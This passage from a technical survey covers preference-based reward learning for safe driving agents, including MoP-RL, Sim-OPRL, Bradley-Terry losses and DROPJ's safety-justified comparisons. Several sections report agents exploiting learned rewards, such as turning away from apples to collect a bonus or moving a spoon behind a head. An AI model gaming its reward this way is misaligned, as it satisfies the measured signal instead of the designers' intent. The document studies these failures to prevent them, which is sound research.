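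The technique also needs somebody who can operate the machine. In the experiments, the researchers drove the car themselves and knew what the reward model had to learn. Arrow keys are enough to control a car seen from above, but a robot arm might need a hand-tracking device, and a large vehicle might need a full remote-driving rig. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that the equipment used to make the original recordings could be reused in the simulator.

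### Segments from the agent's own planning

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) takes segments from calculations that the agent already performs. Its method, MoP-RL, plans with the *cross-entropy method*, which samples many action sequences from a bell curve, predicts their results with the world model and scores them with the reward model. It then fits a new bell curve to the best sequences and repeats. Early rounds contain varied and often poor behaviour, while the last contains the behaviour that the reward model currently scores highest.

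At one randomly chosen moment in each episode, MoP-RL keeps the trajectories from all the rounds, because clips from the last round alone would look almost the same to the people comparing them. It then selects the pairs with the highest *information gain*, which is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. It estimates this with an ensemble of reward networks. Suppose one network gives a 95% chance that the person prefers the first clip and another gives 5%. The average is 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, but each network's own prediction has only 0.29 bits, so the answer should yield about 0.71 bits. If both networks give 50%, the gain is zero, because the clips are probably equally good.

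The method can also train a first reward model without human answers. It trains an imitator on a few demonstrations, runs it inside the world model with different amounts of random action, and fits the reward model on the assumption that less randomness means better behaviour.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a model-free method that learns from preferences. In a simple maze, both received 60 answers. PEBBLE needed 200 training episodes to reach the goal every time, whereas MoP-RL needed 30, or 18 with two demonstrations. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 episodes to train its world model, while PEBBLE used 150 for initial exploration, so MoP-RL used more real experience overall. It would save experience only if the same world model were reused for several tasks or users, as the researchers propose. But in a maze seen through images, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of trials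 after 2,800 episodes and in 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE succeeded in none after 8,300.

All the answers came from a program that made no mistakes and skipped close comparisons. MoP-RL also acts in the real environment while it learns, with an exploration bonus that would be unsafe in a dangerous setting. Its way of choosing segments could still work with a world model trained on safe recordings. Kazantzidis and colleagues object that the planning adds a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues regard the segments as needing no extra computation because the agent has to plan anyway, but this would not be true for an agent that stays out of the real environment until its reward model is finished.

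### Caution about the model and curiosity about the reward

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, a method designed to find a good policy with as few questions as possible, without acting in the real environment during training. It is pessimistic about its learned world model, so it avoids places where the predictions are uncertain, but optimistic about its learned reward model, so it explores any behaviour that might still turn out to be best.

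The program trains several world models and several reward models. Where the world models disagree about the next state, their predictions are probably unreliable, so the program subtracts a penalty u(s, a) in proportion to the disagreement. For each reward model R̂ᵢ, it then computes the policy that maximises the total of

R̂ᵢ(s, a) − w u(s, a),

where w sets the degree of caution. Each policy is the best one if that particular reward model is right. The program runs these policies in the world model and shows the person the pair of trajectories on which the reward models disagree most about the preferred one. The answer helps to rule out a candidate policy. No questions go to behaviour that every reward model considers poor, since an error there would not change the choice of policy. Once the questions are finished, the final policy is cautious about both models and also pays a penalty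 where the reward models disagree.

Better world models reduce the number of questions the agent needs to ask. In the analysis by Pace and colleagues, this number grows in proportion to 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible return and ε_T is the shortfall caused by errors in the world model. If the acceptable shortfall is 20 points and errors in the model account for 10, the agent needs four times as many questions as with a perfect model. If they account for 15, it needs sixteen times as many.

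The researchers compared the method with OPRL, which uses questions about recorded trajectories, and with an online method that uses questions about behaviour in the real environment. The table shows how many answers each method needed to get within 20 points of the best return on a 100-point scale.

| Task | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP, a very small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
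| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated treatment of sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In medicine, imagined trajectories could also let doctors judge synthetic patients without access to real records. In the small test problem, performance fell when the researchers removed the caution about the world model from either the final policy or the choice of questions. Poor recordings also raised the number of answers needed. Recordings of nearly optimal behaviour worked best, but perfectly optimal recordings were less useful because they lacked variety.

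These experiments measured return and did not count accidents. Sim-OPRL avoids uncertain predictions when it generates behaviour for people to judge, so they would seldom judge hazards that the recorded data covers poorly. The final policy should avoid those hazards too, but only because the predictions there are uncertain. If all of Sim-OPRL's reward models make the same mistake about a familiar hazard, they will not disagree about it, so the method will not prioritise asking people about it. In contrast, ReQueST's low-reward segments and DROPJ's deliberate trips onto the grass give the reward model explicit examples of danger.

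## Learning a reward model from comparisons

A planner needs a score for every step it simulates, but a person who compares two clips only says which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed how to train a neural network on such answers to produce scores, and DROPJ uses their method with small changes. In the 2017 experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared clips one to two seconds long. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained with the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, although nobody had written a reward for backflips. All these agents learned by trial and error in simulators, so the experiments did not address safe exploration.

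### The Bradley-Terry model

The method uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Each competitor has a positive strength w, and the first beats the second with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂). In reward learning the competitors are clips. The return R of a clip is the sum of the reward model's scores for its steps, and its strength is exp(R), which is positive even if the return is negative. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

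P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Suppose each clip has 20 steps, and the reward model assigns 0.15 to every step of the first clip and 0.10 to every step of the second. The returns are 3 and 2, so the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Each further point of difference multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7). The Elo system for chess players also converts a difference in points into a probability of winning.

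The person's answer becomes a label μ, which is 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 if they are equal. (In DROPJ, the label can also take other values, depending on the reason for the preference.) Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

L = −μ ln P − (1 − μ) ln(1 − P).

The loss in the example is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person preferred the first clip and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they preferred the second. The slope of the loss with respect to R₁ is P − μ, which is −0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the unexpected answer changes the network almost three times as strongly as the expected one. When the person calls the clips equal, the loss is lowest if both have the same return.

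People also make careless mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9P + 0.05. If the returns differ by 10 and the person picks the clip with the lower return, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, so a single mistake distorts the learned reward less.

A more recent method, from *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), applies the same formula without a separate reward model. It replaces exp(R) with π(τ)^α, where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to the actions in a trajectory and α is a positive constant. This is the Bradley-Terry model with α ln π(τ) as the return, so the comparisons train the policy directly. DROPJ could not use this method because its controller needs an explicit reward to score simulated futures.

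### Labels, sketches and comparisons

ReQueST has to convert its three labels (good, neutral and unsafe) into rewards. In the version that Kazantzidis and colleagues tested, the reward for a step is the predicted probability of "good" multiplied by 10, minus the predicted probability of "unsafe". An engineer chose these weights, so part of the reward function is still written by hand. Under these weights, a step with a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being unsafe scores 0.1, while a step that is certainly neutral scores 0.

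In the arena experiment of Rahtz and colleagues, contractors drew curves called *reward sketches*, which contain more detail. The instructions used a scale from −10 to 10, with the curve at 0 when no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and 10 for one within reach. Near the edge or a red block, the curve had to drop straight to −10. The reward model then learned to predict the height of the curve from a single image.

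Sketches avoided the shortage of successful examples that had made the three labels fail in the arena. But an agent would score highest by standing in front of an apple forever. The researchers therefore programmed a bonus of 100 points for the agent when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 (on a scale from −1 to 1) and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. That pattern normally meant that the agent had just eaten an apple, making it disappear.

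The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, which also made the predicted reward drop sharply. It could then turn back and do it again. At other times, the agent ate an apple but received no bonus because the predicted reward had not reached the threshold. Contractors found it hard to judge distances consistently in the blurry video, so the same height did not always represent the same distance.

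Rahtz and colleagues concluded that a model that takes one image at a time was the wrong choice for this task, since eating an apple is visible only as a change between images. For the three-label version, they had supplied five images at a time. Comparisons alone would not solve this problem, because even if the person can see the apple vanish, the network needs some record of the past to learn from their answer. DROPJ's reward model has this record because its input includes the world model's memory h.

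A person can compare two clips without using a scale or a threshold. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They also trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip, to test whether exact scores would work better. On the robot tasks, exact scores worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

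The table summarises the three kinds of feedback. The times for labels and comparisons come from Car Racing, and those for sketches from the arena.

| | Sparse labels | Reward sketches | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the person | Is this step good, neutral or unsafe? | How well is the agent doing at each moment? | Which clip is better? |
| What the network learns | The probability of each label | The height of the curve | Differences between returns |
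| What an engineer must set | The reward for each label | The scale, and in the arena a bonus | Nothing comparable |
| Human time | 1.66 s per step | About 90 s per 50-step clip | About 7 s per pair of 20-step clips |

The figure of 90 seconds per sketch may be too high, since the contractors completed 700 sketches in ten hours, or about 51 seconds each. Even at that rate, a sketch takes at least a second per step. A comparison takes about 0.18 seconds per step, because the person watches 40 steps and gives one answer.

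### Car Racing results for equal human time

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested sparse labels against comparisons for the same amount of human answering time. Both used clips of human driving inside the world model. In an hour, a person could give about 2,200 labels or 500 comparisons. With 20 minutes or more of answering time, the agents trained on comparisons had considerably higher returns. A second person took 6.39 seconds per comparison, similar to the first person's 7.09.

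The researchers did not report a significance test between sparse labels and plain comparisons. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, though, because comparisons with safety reasons led to a significantly higher return than sparse labels (p = 0.0002), and plain comparisons led to a higher return still. The type of feedback may not explain the whole difference. The two kinds of agent also used clips of different lengths and planned different distances ahead, although the researchers tuned the planning distance for each.

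Plain comparisons did not make the car clearly safer. The person preferred a clip that stayed on the road to one that touched the grass. Between two safe clips, they preferred the one that covered more distance or took a sharp bend. All these answers produced the same label, so the loss gave no more weight to avoiding the grass than to driving faster. Letting the person call two clips equal did not help significantly either (p = 0.18 for the return and 0.49 for the grass rate).

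Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the network more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of their time. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same result. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* argues that comparisons of single states can be easier to collect and give a richer training signal. In driving, however, a single frame does not show whether the car is about to slide off the road.

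### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two returns. If every step's reward rises by 5, each 20-step clip gains 100 points and the predicted answer stays the same. The absolute level of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues shifted it to average zero.

This makes no difference to a planner that compares plans of equal length, as DROPJ's does, but it matters if the agent can end an episode early. When every step scores below zero, the agent loses less by ending the episode quickly, for instance by driving off an edge. When every step scores above zero, it gains by prolonging the episode. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, but they did so because the endings gave the agent clues about its goal.

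The answers also do not show how much better one clip is than another. If people always prefer the first clip, the loss is 0.31 when the returns differ by 1 and 0.007 when they differ by 5. It keeps falling as the difference grows, so the final difference depends on when training stops and on settings that keep the network's weights small. If people choose the first clip only 73% of the time, the best fit is a difference of about 1. The size of a difference therefore reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much harm is at stake.

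Suppose one clip shows a car brushing the kerb, another shows it hitting a pedestrian, and both lose every comparison with clean driving. A reward model can fit these comparisons perfectly while giving both clips the same low score. Comparing the two clips directly would establish which is worse, but not by how much. A planner needs the size of that difference to weigh a small risk of hitting someone against a large gain in time.

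The answers also do not determine which steps in a clip earned the reward. In a 20-step clip, a return of 3 could come from 0.15 at each step or from 3 at the last step alone. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead might act differently in the two cases. Overlapping clips that start at different moments reduce this ambiguity because they divide the same behaviour at different points.

The largest gap concerns situations that no clip shows, such as the rare case in the trolley example of Reddy and colleagues.

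### Misleading cues

A reward model can also fit the answers by relying on something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning. The paper gives a related example from the game CoinRun, where the coin the agent should collect is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right and ignore the coin.

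*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed experiments on this problem. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, tested it on comparisons left out of training, and then trained an agent to maximise the model's scores.

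| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models predicted the answers well, but the agents trained on them did badly. The learned rewards scored the failed behaviour above the successful behaviour (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task), so a weak learning algorithm was not the cause.

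In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon in front of the face. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. A correct reward decreases as the distance |d| grows, but the learned reward decreased as d grew. The two agree in front of the face. Behind the head, the learned reward is higher than at the mouth, so the robot tried to move the spoon there.

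The arm in the reaching task learned to fold up and spin. In the training examples, fast movement had coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, and the spinning arm moved far faster than in any of those examples. When the researchers removed joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model, the arm's performance improved drastically. Removing inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

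More data and larger networks did not reliably help. In the scratching task, the robot still failed when the researchers tried both, removed the irrelevant inputs and kept the answers free of errors. It improved greatly only when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch. Errors in the answers also hurt performance in ways that the usual checks did not reveal. Some reward models that predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons correctly produced worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and predicted 98.5% correctly.

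DROPJ's reward model could have the same weakness. In Car Racing it receives 291 numbers for each step (the memory, the latent state and the action), while the person sees only the decoded picture. Any of these numbers could correlate with good driving by chance, and the tests with changed colours suggest that the model relied on grey and green. Yet in some episodes the agent trained on plain comparisons came close to the return of DrQ-v2, which learned from the true reward. One likely reason is that the controller's limited search gave it less chance to find behaviour that the reward model overrated, whereas Tien and colleagues gave their agents a million training steps to find it.

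### Exploitation of the learned reward

A reward model is most accurate for behaviour like that in its training clips. Optimisation moves the agent towards whatever the model scores highest, and some of the highest scores are errors. Tien and colleagues compared rewards learned from answers containing errors with rewards learned from error-free answers. The rewards learned from answers with errors were closer to the true rewards on the training data, but further from them on the behaviour of the trained agents. The researchers also tried penalising behaviour unlike the training data, but the agent exploited the penalty too and performed even worse.

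Christiano and colleagues found a similar failure when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly. Comparisons of the agent's newer behaviour corrected this, and they concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout learning. DROPJ, by contrast, collects every answer before the agent acts. A stronger planner might therefore find errors in the same reward model that the current planner misses. ReQueST's high-reward clips allow people to keep giving feedback more safely, inside the world model.

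Designers cannot rely on held-out answers to judge whether a reward model is ready. Rahtz and colleagues found that error on held-out sketches was a poor guide to the agent's performance, partly because the sketched clips did not cover the situations the agent later met. They eventually chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the real arena, but acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world task.

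In the most informative but slower check, a researcher used the keyboard to walk around inside the world model while watching a live graph of the predicted reward. The researchers could also start the simulator from a moment where the agent had failed and examine the plans it had rejected. In one case, the agent turned away from a visible apple. It had simulated walking there, but the reward model had not responded to the apple.

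### Judging imperfect pictures

People judge the image on the screen, which may differ from the situation it represents. In Car Racing, a "good" label means that the car has reached a new road tile, but the world model's images do not show individual tiles clearly. The person had to infer whether the car had reached a new tile from the gas pedal and from whether the next bend was getting closer. This problem affects comparisons less, because the person can see which car travelled further.

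Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw the curve at 0 when the video was too blurred to understand. The edge of the arena scores −10, so the reward model learns to score blur well above a clear view of the danger. If the simulated scene becomes blurred as the agent approaches the edge, the planner may choose that route.

DROPJ lets people skip such clips. When two people judged the same 600 pairs, both skipped 172 of them, some because of hallucinated images and others because the case was ambiguous. For example, the instructions said to skip a pair in which one car was leaving the grass and the other was driving onto it. Both are unsafe, so preferring one would endorse it, but calling them equal could also mislead the reward model. Skipping keeps doubtful answers out of the training data, but it also gives the reward model little feedback on the situations that the world model renders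 worst, which the planner still has to score.

A clear picture can also leave out the danger. Tien and colleagues tested a related problem in the feeding task by hiding the food from the reward model, while the answers still depended on spilled food. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. An agent with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. A world model that fails to draw a pothole creates a harder problem, because the person cannot see the pothole either and may prefer the clip in which the car drives over it.

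## Attaching safety reasons to comparisons

Plain comparisons give every preference the same label, whatever the reason for it, so DROPJ asks about safety separately and labels safety-related preferences differently. Its developers first tried the idea on single actions, with a person answering questions while the agent learned.

### Warnings about single actions

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) introduced JPAL-HA (Justified Human Preferences for Active Learning with Hypothetical Actions) in *How to Train Your Agent*. JPAL-HA builds on Frye and Feige's *PARENTING*, in which a person chooses between two actions that the agent proposes. *PARENTING* gives a decisive answer the same label whether the rejected action was merely slower or would have killed the agent.

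In JPAL-HA, the person adds a *warning* if at least one of the two actions is deadly. A preference for the first action has the label 1 with a warning and 0.75 without one. A preference for the second has the label 0 with a warning and 0.25 without one. A tie has the label 0.5.

The answers train the policy without a reward model. If the policy assigns probabilities π₁ and π₂ to the two actions, training moves π₁/(π₁ + π₂) towards the label. With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the policy chooses the first action three times as often as the second. With a label of 1, it is lowest when the policy never chooses the second. The agent can therefore keep trying slower but safe actions while training steers it away from deadly ones.

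A warning also leads to questions about *hypothetical actions*, other moves the agent could make from the same position. The person usually only has to say whether each new move is safe. The agent then carries out the best safe action it has found. This lets it learn about several moves in one visit to a dangerous place.

The method was tested on a small grid in which stepping into water kills the agent. An agent using Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, died at least 20 times before it found the shortest safe route to the goal. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated trials for three methods that ask a person for help.

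| Until the best policy was found | *PARENTING* | With warnings | With warnings and hypothetical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Questions before an action | 26.3 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
| Questions about recorded actions | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Steps taken | 37.7 | 41.9 | 37.8 |

Over 1,000 trials, the agent died about 70 times with *PARENTING* and about 20 times with the full method (p < 0.00001). Warnings alone accounted for more than half of the improvement, but they increased the number of questions. Hypothetical actions brought that number back down, although the paper gives no separate count of the extra questions they involve. When the agent was made less inclined to ask, it needed about two fewer questions per trial, but deaths per trial rose from 0.02 to 0.13.

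Eight people also trained a small wheeled robot on a physical copy of the grid, which took about five minutes on average. On a computer alone they needed 3 minutes and 45 seconds, and the fastest person answered the 27 questions in 2 minutes and 40 seconds, or 5.9 seconds per question.

These results show that a warning takes little effort to give and can prevent deaths, but they cover only a world with four moves and one obvious danger. The agent has to wait for each answer, as in *PARENTING*, and a person could not easily judge a single steering command in a car. DROPJ keeps the warning but applies it to clips from the world model, and it uses the answers to train a reward model instead of a policy.

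### DROPJ's questions and labels

In DROPJ, a person is shown a pair of clips and judges whether the first is safe, then whether the second is. The person is asked which clip is better, or whether they are equal, only if both are safe. The label depends on two *justification weights*, each above 0.5 and at most 1. The safety weight w_s applies when safety decides the preference, and the default weight w_def applies for any other reason, such as covering more distance or taking a sharp bend well. Kazantzidis and colleagues used w_s = 1 and w_def = 0.75 in their main experiments.

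| Is clip 1 safe? | Is clip 2 safe? | Which is better? | Label μ | Label with the main weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | w_s | 1 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 1 − w_s | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Clip 1 | w_def | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Clip 2 | 1 − w_def | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The person never states a reason in this version, because the program infers it from the two safety answers. If the person calls only one clip safe, the program also infers that they prefer that clip. A stationary car on the road therefore ranks above a fast car that briefly touches the kerb. A person who thinks the contact was worth the gain in speed can only say so by calling the second clip safe.

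The safety questions take little extra time. The first annotator needed 7.88 seconds per pair, compared with 7.09 for a plain comparison, so 500 pairs took about 66 minutes instead of 59.

Because two unsafe clips get a label of 0.5, the answers do not rank degrees of danger. A clip where the car has one wheel on the kerb for a single step counts the same as one where it is on the grass throughout. This matters when the agent has no safe option left, for example when the car is already sliding and can only control how far it leaves the road.

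The answers also don't directly teach recovery. Under the instructions, a clip counts as unsafe if the car is returning from the grass to the road, so the person has to skip the pair if the other clip shows a car that stays on the grass. The reward model can still learn recovery indirectly. If it has learned to score grass below road, a plan that gets back to the road within a few steps will have a higher predicted return than one that stays on the grass.

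### Several reasons in one comparison

In Obstacle Car Racing, a clip can be unsafe because of grass, a pothole or another car. Each reason has its own weight, and the gravest reason present in either clip determines the label. Suppose the first clip shows the car hitting another car while on the grass, and the second shows clean driving. The crash is the gravest reason, so the label is 1 − w_car and the grass has no effect on it. In general, if the gravest reason has the weight w, the label is

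μ = w if the person prefers the first clip, 0.5 if the clips are equal, and 1 − w if the person prefers the second.

The person only picks the most serious reason from a short list and then picks the better clip. The program preselects "Default", which saves a click when both clips are safe. Answers took 8.66 seconds on average with potholes and 9.07 with potholes and cars. The increase in answers from 500 to 1,000 and then to 1,500 added more time than the slower answers did. At these speeds, answering takes about 2.4 hours with potholes alone and 3.8 hours with both.

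This version can rank some unsafe clips that the simpler one treats as equal. If one clip shows a crash and the other only grass, the formula lets the person choose "Car" and prefer the grass clip. Two crashes of different force would still normally count as equal.

The formula can also give a preference the wrong weight. Suppose both clips show the car hitting a pothole and one also shows it on the grass. If a person prefers the clip without grass, the grass is the reason, but the label uses the pothole weight because the pothole is the more serious reason present. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention that other ways of combining reasons might give interesting results, but they tested only this one.

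Because the weights are applied only after the person has answered, an operator can change them and retrain the reward model without collecting new answers. This made it practical to compare many settings.

### How a label changes the reward

Kazantzidis and colleagues do not calculate the difference in return that each label calls for, but it follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss for one pair is lowest when the predicted probability P equals the label μ. Since P depends only on the difference d between the two returns, setting 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) = μ gives

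d = ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

| Label μ | Difference in return with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 1 | No limit |

A plain comparison already has the label 1 when a person prefers a clip on the road to one on the grass. With the weights 0.75 and 1, DROPJ leaves that label unchanged and softens the labels of other comparisons. The safety questions therefore limit how much reward the model can assign to speed, distance and good cornering, rather than directly raising the penalty for grass.

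For example, suppose the reward model gives a fast clip 3 points more than a slow one, so that P = 0.95. In plain comparisons the label is 1, so training increases the difference slightly, whereas in DROPJ the label is 0.75, so training reduces the difference towards 1.10. If both kinds of agent have learned the same penalty for touching the grass, the DROPJ agent has less to gain from risking that penalty for speed.

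The softer label also treats small and large advantages alike. If three safe clips show the car driving fast, driving slowly and standing still, the reward model fits the label for any one pair exactly when the two returns differ by 1.10. But if fast driving beats slow driving by 1.10 and slow driving beats standing still by 1.10, fast driving must beat standing still by 2.20, so the model cannot fit all three labels exactly. Its total loss is lowest when neighbouring clips differ by about 0.76 and the fastest and stationary clips by 1.51. The model still learns that faster is better, but it compresses the differences, which may explain part of DROPJ's loss of speed.

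By the same calculation, small changes to a weight near 1 can have large effects. Lowering a weight from 1 to 0.98 replaces an unlimited difference with a target of 3.89, whereas lowering it from 0.77 to 0.75 only reduces the target from 1.21 to 1.10.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Kazantzidis and colleagues support the method with Theorem 1, which states that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives. The proof divides the comparisons into those with at least one unsafe clip and those with two safe clips, and compares how strongly each kind changes the network. For one comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in return has magnitude |P − μ|.

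When the network is undecided (P = 0.5), the slope is 0.5 for an answer about safety (label 1) and 0.25 for an answer about speed (label 0.75), so the safety answer changes the network twice as strongly. The researchers compare this to giving safety examples more weight in training.

With these weights, the argument holds only while P is below 0.875, because above that the safety answer has the smaller slope. If the network is 90% sure of the preferred clip, for example, the slope is 0.10 for the safety label and 0.15 for the other. Kazantzidis and colleagues stated the argument without this restriction in the conference version. In the later version, they limit it to uncertain predictions but keep the wording of the theorem the same. Above 0.875, the softer label still helps safety by reducing the value of speed.

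Two other details weaken the proof. Pairs with two unsafe clips belong to the safety group, but their label is 0.5, so they have no effect on an undecided network. The total effect also depends on the number of comparisons of each kind. With 100 safety labels of 1 and 1,000 other labels of 0.75, the slopes at P = 0.5 add up to 50 for safety and 250 for everything else. DROPJ's data did not have this second problem, since 325 of the 428 pairs that at least one of two annotators answered contained an unsafe clip. There were so many because the driver in the world model had left the road on purpose.

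The comparison with extra weight is also inexact. Counting a safety example twice would double its slope but would not change its target or limit the value of speed. The softer default label does limit the value of speed, so the difference in targets explains the method better than the difference in slopes.

The proof establishes a bias during training, under certain conditions, but gives no upper limit on how often the finished agent enters an unsafe state. The slopes concern only the judged clips, while the agent's behaviour also depends on how the reward model scores other situations and on the plans available to the controller. Evidence that DROPJ drives more safely therefore has to come from experiments.

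### Less grass and a lower return

In Car Racing, the reasons made a clear difference from 300 comparisons onwards, with DROPJ's grass rate lower than that of plain comparisons both with and without ties. The researchers then compared the best model of each kind over ten test episodes, correcting for multiple comparisons.

| DROPJ compared with | p-value for the return | p-value for the grass rate |
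|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons without ties | 0.1624 | 0.0036 |
| Plain comparisons with ties | 0.0058 | 0.0215 |

DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than either alternative. The only alternative with a significantly higher return was the version with ties. DROPJ also had a lower grass rate than the agent trained on sparse labels from the same kind of human driving (p = 0.0149).

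Kazantzidis and colleagues observed that DROPJ slowed down before bends and kept the whole car on the road, while the other agents often didn't slow down and briefly touched the grass or spun out. They suggest using plain comparisons for a race and DROPJ for driving in a city centre.

They also trained reward models with sixteen combinations of weights. Each cell below gives the mean return, followed by the grass rate.

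| | w_s = 0.6 | w_s = 0.75 | w_s = 0.9 | w_s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_def = 0.6 | 446; 0.475 | 1,082; 0.214 | 1,272; 0.131 | 1,986; 0.002 |
| w_def = 0.75 | −235; 0.509 | 1,014; 0.192 | 1,332; 0.117 | 2,097; 0.000 |
| w_def = 0.9 | −365; 0.567 | −173; 0.536 | 1,095; 0.217 | 2,034; 0.011 |
| w_def = 1 | −658; 0.765 | −689; 0.788 | 547; 0.192 | 2,423; 0.063 |

The bottom right cell, with both weights at 1, is equivalent to plain comparisons with ties. Lowering the default weight to 0.75 reduced the grass rate from 0.063 to 0.000, or from about 63 steps per episode to almost none. The return fell by 326 points, or 13%.

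The return combines progress and safety, so it understates the loss of progress. The car earns 10 points for each new tile and loses 1 for each step on the grass. A return of 2,423 with 63 steps on the grass therefore corresponds to about 249 tiles, and DROPJ's 2,097 points correspond to about 210. The safer car covered about 39 fewer tiles, or 16%.

Kazantzidis and colleagues conclude from the grid that the safety gains come strictly from the justifications. In the right-hand column, every default weight below 1 produced a lower grass rate than plain comparisons, which supports this conclusion, but the other columns do not support it. In three settings, the safety weight is higher than the default weight, as Theorem 1 requires, but still below 1. Their grass rates were 0.214, 0.131 and 0.117, all higher than the 0.063 for plain comparisons. So weighting safety above speed was not enough,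 and the safety weight also had to be 1.

One possible explanation is that a safety weight below 1 caps the total penalty for an unsafe clip. With a weight of 0.9, the loss is lowest when the unsafe clip scores 2.20 points less than the safe one, whether the car touches the grass for one step or for twenty. Over twenty steps, that is only 0.11 points per step. With a weight of 1, training can keep increasing the penalty. The researchers did not test this explanation.

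Very low default weights also hurt performance. At 0.6, the car spent slightly more time on the grass than at 0.75, and its return was lower. The researchers attribute this to the car driving worse overall, since an agent that learns little about driving well also has more trouble staying on the road.

The DROPJ agent remained cautious when the researchers changed the track after training. On a narrower road, the agent trained on plain comparisons with ties could not stay on the road unless the researchers adjusted its planner. The DROPJ agent tried to stay on the road even when the car barely fitted. It usually did so in very sharp bends too, even if it had to stop. Stopping is safe in this game, but a car that stops in a bend on a public road could cause a collision, and none of DROPJ's measures would record that risk.

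### Trade-offs among grass, potholes and cars

With potholes on the road, the agent trained with a default weight of 0.75 and safety weights of 1 had lower grass and pothole rates than the agent trained with all three weights set to 1. It also had a higher return, partly because the other agent got stuck in potholes more often and lost time. Safety and progress therefore do not always conflict, since some accidents slow the car down.

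Changing the weights shifted the balance between the two dangers. With the pothole weight lowered to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the grass weight lowered to 0.95 instead, the car avoided nearly all potholes but spent more time on the grass, because it kept well away from them even when that meant leaving the road.

A larger reduction did more harm. With a grass weight of 0.6, the car hardly took account of the grass and could drive far off the track. With a pothole weight of 0.6, it often got stuck. The return also fell in both cases, because progress depended on avoiding the danger whose weight had been reduced.

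With other cars added, the lower default weight no longer gave a clear advantage. Returns were slightly below 2,000 both with all four weights at 1 and with only the default lowered to 0.75. The table shows how the other settings changed the accident rates compared with setting all weights to 1.

| Default | Grass | Pothole | Car | Effect on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fewer collisions with cars, more grass and potholes |
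| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Almost no grass, more potholes and collisions |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | Very few potholes and no collisions, more grass |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | Least grass, more collisions and slightly more potholes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | Slightly less grass, more potholes and slightly more collisions |

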